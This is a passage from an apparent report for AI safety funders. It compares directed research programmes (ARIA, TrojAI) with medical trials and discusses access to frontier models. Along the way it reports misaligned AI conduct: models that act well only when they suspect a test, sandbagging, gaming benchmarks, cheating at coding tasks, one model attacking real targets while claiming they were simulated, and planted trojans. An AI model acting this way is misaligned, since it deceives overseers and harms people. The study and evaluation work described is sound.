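METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Most real work is messier, and models do worse on it. The people METR timed also knew little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at judgement tasks too. METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

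Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but a growing one means that the capability that matters in everyday research may be doubling more slowly than METR's figure.

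A horizon 35 times longer also doesn't make a model 35 times as dangerous or as useful. One more doubling might add nothing to a model's ability to do harm, or it might let the model finish a cyberattack. The horizon doesn't measure whether a model is honest or stays within its instructions. A director can use it to estimate when models will be able to do a certain kind of checkable work, but should be much more careful about using it for anything else.

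Even specialists have trouble forecasting AI progress a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. A working week is about 40 hours, so by November models were near the top of her range, though on a different set of tasks.

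The doubling time may shrink. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), partly because AI was helping with the research. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months halfway through a three-year programme, the total increase would be about 11,600-fold instead of 512-fold. No funder can write a sensible three-year specification that covers models across that range.

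### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is an example of a multi-year plan affected by faster AI progress. ARIA gave it £59 million over four years under David Dalrymple, a software engineer and AI safety researcher (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). The Next Web (2024) reported Dalrymple's complaint that AI companies' safety methods relied on finite samples and guaranteed nothing. By the rule of three, for example, 520 answers with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

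He wanted mathematical proof instead. For an AI system that helps balance an electricity grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as the probability of a blackout exceeding a set limit. An AI system would then propose a way to control the grid, together with a proof that it met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and the system would control the grid only if the proof passed. Dalrymple called the AI that enforces such limits a gatekeeper. Ammann says the programme hoped its demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

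ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. For the tools, it funded 22 projects on the underlying mathematics and set aside £14.2 million for software, with contracts of 27 to 30 months and a decision after 12 months on whether to stop, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). For the applications, it chose nine teams for a first phase, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The machine-learning work, which was to train AI systems to write the models and proofs, had the largest single award, £18 million for one non-profit, or 31% of the budget. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It opened the competition for the main award in June 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

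ARIA never made that award. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. General models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and he now expected them to gain many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop the competition until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive agreed to this on a call.

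ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications, which would have tested gatekeepers in physical systems such as power grids. ARIA says the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that fast progress had disproved this. Safer, restricted access to AI looks less attractive if anyone can already use a powerful general model. ARIA let the nine first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director.

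In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, moving the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people check what has been proved. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity, where software that provably lacks certain flaws could protect against attackers who use AI. In DARPA tests, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness had already survived sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. But such proofs took people an enormous amount of work, which AI might now do.

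ARIA also changed how it funds teams. In the cybersecurity call, it accepts applications continuously, reviews them every quarter and has teams work in eight-week sprints. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that this is meant to let teams reset their ambitions as AI improves. At a four-month doubling time, models improve by a factor of about 1.4 in eight weeks, which is much easier to plan for than a factor of 512 over three years. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

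ARIA spends taxpayers' money, but its experience is useful to philanthropists because its directors have the same power as Wellcome Leap's to choose teams and change course. A charity with a small board could have stopped the award just as fast, but it might have made a different choice afterwards. ARIA looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, whereas a donor who cares only about preventing a catastrophe could keep funding work with no obvious economic return.

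### Good steering or a lost aim

Stopping the £18 million award looks like good management. Dalrymple relied on a run of four or five models rather than one impressive release, and METR's measurements agreed with his impression. Fast progress in writing proofs was also likely to continue, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. METR's time horizon is a better guide here than it would be for research that depends on judgement. By May 2026, Ammann could cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line piece of scientific software, a job that would have taken people between 2 and 17 weeks. The test makes Dalrymple's forecast look reasonable, although rewriting software isn't the same as writing proofs.

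The cancellation mainly hurt the applicants, who had spent months on proposals for the award. ARIA could have reduced that harm by stating in advance what would make the award unnecessary, such as a public model reaching a certain score at writing proofs. Even in an agency designed for quick decisions to stop work, a director had not thought of stopping a competition. Donors who copy the model should not assume that directors will stop work just because they are free to.

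The case against ARIA's new course is that it mostly leaves the original safety aim unmet. In 2024 ARIA wanted to change how powerful AI is deployed, so that a system pursuing the wrong goals could act only within proven limits. The cybersecurity projects mostly protect other software from attack. That would be valuable in a world with dangerous AI, and the work on containing agents is closer to the original aim. But a power company could run perfectly secure software and still hand control of its network to an AI system that nobody had proved safe.

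Faster progress doesn't explain this change as well as it explains the cancelled award. If powerful AI arrives sooner, training a specialised model may waste money, but limiting what powerful AI can do becomes more urgent. Ammann's stronger reason is that governments and companies now seem less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. That may well be true, but METR's graph can't show it. The pace of progress alone also doesn't show that companies will release dangerous models openly, because companies decide what to release.

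A donor who supported the 2024 plan should therefore judge the two decisions differently. They should welcome the cancellation of the award, because it replaced one means of getting proof-writing AI with a cheaper one. Giving up on a gatekeeper consensus changed the programme's purpose, so the donor would have reason to expect a fresh decision on whether to keep paying. The change may still have been right, because a smaller goal that is achievable can do more good than an ambitious one that isn't.

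Accountability is also a problem, because it is hard to say a programme has failed if it can rewrite its goal whenever AI advances. Ammann defines narrow success as credible demonstrations on important systems before the programme ends, and expects the most important applications to come later from other people. She also plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. Wellcome Leap's Uzima programme will have less room to change its goal, because people will know which number it was meant to halve. ARIA has at least kept both its first and second theses online, so outsiders can see how much changed.

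### Medicine's moving targets

Defenders of the health model can reply that diseases change too, sometimes in the middle of a trial. In the first randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948, 4 of 55 patients on the drug died within six months, against 14 of 52 on bed rest alone. But the bacteria in many of the treated patients soon became resistant. Five years later, most of the early advantage had gone, with 32 of the 55 dead, against 35 of the 52. Researchers learned to give several drugs at once, because a bacterium that resists one will probably still die from another.

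Influenza changes every year, so experts at the World Health Organization meet twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccine. Manufacturers then need about six months to produce it, and the virus sometimes changes in the meantime. American health officials estimated that the vaccine prevented about 60% of flu illness that led to a doctor's visit in the winter of 2010–11, but only 19% in 2014–15, when a new variant spread after the experts had chosen the strains.

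Health agencies manage this by keeping the procedure fixed while the vaccine's contents change. Manufacturers grow the new strain in much the same way as the old one, and regulators approve the updated vaccine without another large trial that counts cases, because they have decades of evidence that similar vaccines protect people in similar ways. An AI safety funder might similarly want researchers to be able to apply a proven training method to each new model without starting again.

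### How RECOVERY kept one protocol

An adaptive platform trial applies the same idea to research. It keeps its hospitals, rules and main outcome in place while adding and dropping treatments, whereas an ordinary trial tests a fixed set of treatments and then closes. The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, which enrolled its first patient in March 2020.

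A doctor entered a patient's details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of the available treatments. The website initially assigned twice as many patients to usual care alone as to each treatment, because several treatments shared that comparison group. The main outcome was death within 28 days. An independent committee reviewed the results as they came in, but the people running the trial did not see them. When a treatment had enough patients to show whether it worked, or clearly wasn't working, the organisers closed that part of the trial and continued the others.

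RECOVERY's investigators calculated their sample size much as they would for a vaccine trial. If 20% of patients on usual care died, 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 on usual care would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a drop to 16%, even with a strict significance threshold of 0.01. The trial enrolled enough patients to test dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in under three months. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given it died, compared with 41.4% on usual care, so it saved roughly one life for every eight such patients treated.

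| Treatment | Patients given it | Deaths with treatment | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 1,616 | 23% | 22% |
| Tocilizumab | 2,022 | 31% | 35% |
| Aspirin | 7,351 | 17% | 17% |
| Baricitinib | 4,148 | 12% | 14% |

The death rate under usual care, shown in the last column, fell from about 26% in the dexamethasone comparison to 14% in the baricitinib comparison in 2021. By then, doctors had learned more, the virus and the patients had changed, and usual care included dexamethasone or a similar steroid for almost everyone. The tocilizumab figures don't fit this trend because its patients were sicker than most.

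RECOVERY's comparisons remained valid despite this because the trial compared patients on each treatment with usual-care patients who joined at the same time. If its organisers had instead tested a useless drug in 2021 against the usual-care patients of spring 2020, the drug would have seemed to cut the death rate by almost half, from 26% to 14%. An AI researcher makes the same mistake by testing a safety method on this year's model and using last year's model as the control.

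Some of RECOVERY's findings still became outdated. The trial found that a pair of laboratory-made antibodies reduced deaths from 30% to 24% among patients who had not yet produced antibodies of their own. Half a year later, the Omicron variant had spread, and the antibodies barely worked against it. American regulators restricted their use in January 2022, but RECOVERY's hospitals and methods were still available to test other treatments.

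### When a new model fails in a new way

An AI safety programme could borrow this structure. A director could keep one set of rules and one group of testers, drop methods that fail, add promising ones, and repeat the untreated comparison whenever a new model comes out. That would work well if new models differed from old ones only in how often they showed the same faults.

The comparison with RECOVERY fails when AI systems develop new kinds of fault. RECOVERY could keep measuring deaths as COVID-19 changed, because every variant could kill. But a chatbot that can only write text may give harmful advice, while an agent with access to a computer may break into somebody else's. A three-year programme designed around harmful answers would not measure break-ins, so a method could pass every test while doing nothing to prevent them. TrojAI, an American programme on hidden sabotage in AI models,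 began with image classifiers and later had to cover language models. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is even harder to plan for because it can make the existing tests less reliable.

METR has had to keep changing its own measure for similar reasons. In January 2026 it ran earlier models on its new tasks to link its old and new results, but it re-estimated only 14 of 33. The rest were no longer available, needed too much technical work, or were too weak to affect the trend. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. By May the best models were so good at METR's tasks that it marked any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and it later added longer tasks and tasks that need judgement. A programme that changes its tests partway through should expect jumps as large as those in January, and should run several models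 on both versions so its director can tell whether the models or the tests have changed.

Updating a flu vaccine also depends on knowledge that AI safety researchers don't have yet. Regulators trust the new version because the immune system responds to it much as it did to the last one. A training method that makes one model more honest may do nothing for a model with a different design, or may teach it to hide its mistakes better. Researchers can find out only by trying the method on several generations of models. Fast progress helps with this, because new models come out a few months apart and a three-year programme could test the method on many of them.

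Some results should remain valid after AI advances beyond the models that inspired them. If a mathematical proof shows that a firewall will never let through a certain kind of message, a more capable attacker cannot make the proof wrong. This is a good argument for ARIA's choice of cybersecurity, whatever one thinks of the aim it replaced. The protection still depends on whether people specified the right kind of message and whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, and a better attacker will look for mistakes there. Ammann therefore wants part of the money to help people check specifications and assumptions.

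## Studying models that private companies hold

A team that wants to test its safety method on each new generation of frontier models needs the consent of the companies that own them. Medical researchers seldom need such consent, and they start with data, laws and institutions that other people paid for. AI safety researchers have only partial substitutes for these.

### What medical funders can take for granted

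The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive started in 1971, holds the shapes of more than 200,000 proteins and similar molecules. Most journals won't publish a new structure unless its discoverers deposit it there. Working out one structure in a laboratory costs very roughly $100,000, so replacing the archive would cost over $20 billion, or 400 times the budget of a typical Wellcome Leap programme. A funder's teams can download all of it on their first day. The genome of the tuberculosis bacterium has also been public since 1998, so vaccine designers can look up the bacterium's proteins.

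Trial registries help funders avoid paying for something that has already failed. American law requires the sponsors of most drug trials beyond the earliest stage to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and usually to post the results within a year of collecting the main data. A funder can then see who else has tested a drug and whether the investigators changed their main outcome. However, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2020 that sponsors had posted only 41% of results on time. AI safety tests have no such registry, so a funder may never hear about a method that three companies have already tried and dropped.

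Funders save years of preparation when trial sites already exist. The M72 trial's 54 sites needed nurses, laboratories and willing volunteers, and Gates MRI chose the five countries partly because they had experience of tuberculosis and vaccine research. That is probably one reason enrolment finished so early. These countries also already had ethics committees, which review a trial's plans and can refuse permission, so the funders didn't have to devise a way to protect 20,000 people. Even so, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome set aside about $550 million for M72, as much as eleven typical Leap programmes. That money would have bought much less if they had needed to set up the clinics and the rules first.

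Medicine was not always this open. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, the company behind M72, for concealing trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine had failed to help children and teenagers. GSK settled and agreed to post trial results online, and in 2007 Congress required trial sponsors in general to do the same. AI companies could eventually come under similar rules, but a three-year programme has to work with the access it can get now.

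### What each level of access can answer

Outsiders can study an AI model at several depths, and some safety questions are out of reach at the shallower ones.

| What researchers can see | A question they can answer | A question they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | How often does it give harmful advice? | Does it behave well only because it suspects a test? |
| Its activations and parameters | Does its behaviour change when researchers suppress its recognition of a test? | Which part of training caused the fault? |
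| Its training data and earlier versions | When did the fault appear, and did training reward it? | Would the company's staff notice the fault in daily use? |
| The company's own records and staff | Do its monitors cover every place where the model runs? | How will people outside the company use the model? |

Testers who see only a model's answers can measure most of what a benchmark measures. Companies sometimes give testers more access without revealing the model's internals. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes providing some testers with versions of a model without its safeguards, which helps show what a criminal could do after bypassing them. Several testers could also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, to look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

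A model's parameters are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes from them while it handles a particular request. Researchers who can read the activations can look for signs that the model recognises a test. They give it many requests, some from tests and some from real work, and record a list of activations, x, for each. They then find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, such that

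w·x + b

is usually positive for tests and negative for real work. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the researchers can also change the activations while the model is running, they can remove this signal by replacing x with

x′ = x − [(w·x) ÷ (w·w)] w

Now w·x′ is always zero, so the formula gives the same result for a test as for real work. If a model misbehaves in 5% of tests normally and in 20% after this change, much of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Researchers should repeat the experiment with random weights in place of w, because changing activations can disrupt a model in other ways. An unchanged rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may also store the same information somewhere else.

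Access to the parameters also lets researchers retrain a model to test how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to see whether a malicious user could make it dangerous in biology or hacking. It asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than redo the work, because few organisations beyond the large AI companies have the equipment and skills to repeat it.

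Earlier versions of a model help explain where a fault came from. If a model cheats at programming tasks, a team can test the versions the company saved during training, find the interval in which the cheating began, and look at what the model was practising then. Training records are also the obvious place to check whether training simply taught a model to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders find this hard to tell.

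Even with complete access to a finished model, outside evaluators would miss some of the dangers. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally for months before anyone else sees them. Apollo wants to do this testing itself, with the same access as an employee, so it stands to benefit from the argument, but the timing of the break-in supports its case.

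### Working without a company's permission

Open-weight models give every team full access to activations and parameters, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 that involved no company, while METR assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. But a funder has to wait for developers to release suitable models. TrojAI, for example, could not move on to language models until some were openly available.

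When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If capability doubles every four months, the leaders would be ahead by a factor of between

2^(3 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.7 and 2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

This compares V4 only with models that the public can use. If a company's staff have been working with a better model for another three months, the factor rises to between 2.8 and 4.8. DeepSeek also judged its own product, so the true lag could be longer.

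A lag of this size doesn't matter much for many research questions. A team developing a better way to detect when a model recognizes a test can learn a good deal by starting with V4. The lag matters more when a fault appears only above a certain level of ability or comes from one company's training. Studying DeepSeek's models, for example, could not have explained why Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets while claiming they were simulated.

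Most open-weight developers also keep their training data private. A few research groups, including the nonprofit EleutherAI, publish everything. Each of EleutherAI's Pythia models comes with 154 versions saved during training, but the largest model has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, but its training data is not public. A programme that wants to study a model's complete training history therefore has to use a much weaker model than Kimi K2.

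Shared computers help with the cost of running these models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 fills a terabyte of memory, which takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, more than many university groups have. Researchers can apply to use Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced chips. The US National Science Foundation has given $9 million to a project at Northeastern University that hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter their activations over the internet. The project is probably the nearest thing in AI to the Protein Data Bank, but researchers can't use it to study the internals of Claude or GPT.

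### What $50 million buys

A directed programme is much too small to avoid the companies by training its own frontier model. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that price, a $50 million programme could pay for a twentieth of one run. If the growth continued for the programme's three years, the price would rise about another 14-fold (2.4³).

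The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than on the final training of models it released. A Leap programme's budget is 1% of that, and companies probably spend far more now.

The same money pays for much more work on weaker models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 used 2.79 million hours of chip time, which would have cost $5.6 million to rent. A programme with $50 million could pay for eight such runs, though DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of learning how to do it. Testing and investigation cost even less. METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, so the same $50 million could support three of them for three years.

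Access to a company's model is worth more to a programme than any computing the programme could buy. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion training a model up to the last stage, which costs $10 million. If the company lends the model to a team at that point, the team can spend $20 million to run the last stage twice, once with its safety method and once without. The same comparison from scratch would cost over $1 billion. The saving is smaller for methods that alter earlier stages or reinforcement learning, an increasingly expensive stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

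### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, AI companies mostly gave outside testers temporary access to a nearly finished model and controlled what the testers wrote about it. Contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep an unreleased model's outputs confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for secrets and factual errors.

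Outsiders can find mistakes when companies share more information with them. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report which concluded that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, but METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

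In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, frontier AI companies promised to go further by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the training, testing and use of their models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower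 rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI named four assessors of its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in reading models' internal workings). Each publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

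| Assessor | What it studies | What it may publish | What the company can keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access like an employee's | Its own risk assessments | Certain sensitive findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |
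| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Lessons as the work goes on | Confidential information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

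Apollo Research has six people and four months for its pilot of embedded evaluations at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team must be able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms, which bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Under these terms, Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

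Critics told NPR that OpenAI had promised much more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to give deeper access over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The pilot is still a large improvement on the 2025 contracts, because assessors can now tell readers what they couldn't see.

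Redactions can nevertheless leave readers with little to check. METR began its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in August, before its staff moved in, and estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The access did, however, allow METR to go beyond what Anthropic had told the public in an August report, which was that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. From figures in the private version of that report, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

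A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December because the missing details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement, in which a company can keep its manufacturing secrets out of journals but must disclose them to the regulator to sell the drug.

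These agreements are a useful precedent for a directed programme but a poor fit. They cover a few evaluators for weeks or months, while a Leap programme might have 13 teams working for three years. A director would also lose some control over who takes part if a company had to approve every researcher. If teams can't publish their results on internal models, others can't repeat or build on that work. A director would have to negotiate these terms before inviting proposals, since no team can plan its research without knowing which models it can access.

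A funder that works closely with a company must protect its independence. In House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, complained that Matt Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA after accepting a lobbying role with Anthropic. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. Many AI safety donors would face a similar question, because they made their money in AI.

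### What the law requires

Companies give most of this access voluntarily, so they can stop giving it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, a leading British safety institute. AISI did test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving an AI regulator the powers of a drug regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power only to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether a company is complying when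 other information isn't enough.

That power doesn't help a philanthropist directly, because research teams can't apply for access under it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI doesn't help either, because it requires large developers to describe how far they used outside evaluators but not to use any. A better precedent for researchers is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to share data with approved researchers who study certain risks to society. Lawmakers could extend this to AI models, although sharing a model's parameters is riskier than sharing data about posts and advertisements.

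### How M72 left GSK

Drug candidates are private property too, yet health funders work on them. GSK began developing M72, a tuberculosis vaccine candidate, in the early 2000s with two nonprofit partners, and shared the cost with the Gates Foundation. In 2020, after a promising phase 2b trial, it handed further development to Gates MRI. In July 2026 Gates MRI agreed that the Serum Institute of India would manufacture M72's antigen, the component that triggers an immune response to the tuberculosis bacterium. According to Wellcome's *Manufacturer agreed for the M72/AS01E TB vaccine candidate, pending trial outcomes*, Serum expects to invest more than $100 million of its own money, though the trial is still running. Learning to make the antigen takes a long time, and the partners want doses ready soon after any approval.

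GSK still makes AS01E, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and will supply it to Serum under a separate agreement. Without it, Serum would have an antigen but no finished vaccine. AS01E is a half-strength version of an ingredient in Shingrix, GSK's shingles vaccine, which brings in more than £3 billion a year.

The deal was possible partly because M72 was worth little to GSK commercially. Most people with tuberculosis live in countries that can't pay high prices, and a final trial would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI company's newest model, by contrast, is its main product. The company might give away an older model more readily, and OpenAI did give away gpt-oss. But older models fall behind quickly, so researchers would often be studying faults that no longer matter and missing new ones.

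Giving M72 to another organization was also safe. Patents let a drug company reveal how a product works and still stop rivals from copying it, and a stolen vaccine antigen is useless as a weapon. An AI company relies much more on secrecy, because anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it. If the model can break into computer systems, a leak could be dangerous as well as expensive, so even a company that cared only about safety would have good reason to refuse to share the parameters.

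AI companies come much closer to matching the way GSK divided the vaccine, when it passed on the antigen and kept the ingredient it valued most. An AI company can let researchers read a model's activations or train a copy of the model on the company's computers, without releasing the parameters. The 2026 agreements already work roughly like this. A funder should probably ask for more access of this kind rather than for a copy of the model.

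The health funders' money gave them more bargaining power than an AI safety donor's would. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome could offer $550 million for a trial that GSK didn't want to fund alone. An AI company that spends billions on research doesn't need another $50 million. It may care more about its engineers' time, which a programme could save by employing people who know the company's systems to support the outside teams.

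M72 had already done well in one trial, and the partners also agreed on what the next one would measure. Serum can risk $100 million because it knows roughly which result would lead to approval and which organisations buy vaccines for poorer countries. No result in AI safety research yet gives a company a similar reason to prepare to use a method before testing is finished.

### Who decides whether a safety method is used

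If GSK keeps supplying its ingredient for the M72 vaccine, regulators and buyers will decide whether people in Malawi receive it. But only the companies that train frontier models can apply a new safety method to them. Even if a programme shows that a method works very well on open-weight models, those companies might never use it.

A company might reasonably say no. Suppose a method halves the rate of severe false reports but makes a model 10% more expensive to run. A company that spends $5 billion a year running its models would pay an extra $500 million a year, ten times what the whole programme cost. Its customers might not notice the improvement, and its competitors might not adopt the method. A health ministry also weighs a vaccine's price against its benefits, but it is protecting its own citizens, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who never bought it.

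Access to a model doesn't give researchers a say in the company's decisions. When outside assessors reviewed the tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI chose which of their recommendations to adopt, though it published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if outside findings have little influence on what a company decides.

Goodfire probably has the most direct route to influence of the four assessors at OpenAI, because its findings go mainly to the researchers who can act on them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He has a point, but a programme that develops safety methods could benefit from working that closely with a company. Company engineers who help shape a method from the start can rule out versions that would be too slow or expensive, and are more likely to use the final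 version, but they shouldn't also decide whether it works.

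## Independent testing on hidden data: the TrojAI programme

In TrojAI, a now-finished directed programme on AI safety, people other than a method's developers decided whether it worked. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019 to find trojans in AI models. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model to be set off by a trigger, such as a particular phrase or image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

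Many AI safety donors worry about models that behave well until circumstances change, and a trojan is a simple form of that fault. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole programme. Reese managed the programme and his co-authors built or tested the detectors, so they had reason to present it favourably, but they are frank about what went wrong.

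### Separate teams and hidden models

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals, described a two-year programme in which the second year's funding depended on results. The plan was to support 8 to 10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 students and junior researchers. Teams were to share their code and ideas instead of competing. IARPA chose four lead organisations: the chip designer Arm, the defence contractor Peraton, and two Californian research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. IARPA extended the programme in 2022, and the last round of tests dates from December 2024.

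Four other organisations did the testing: NIST (the US standards agency), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Together they built 19,264 models for the programme and planted trojans in about half, so they knew which ones a detector should flag.

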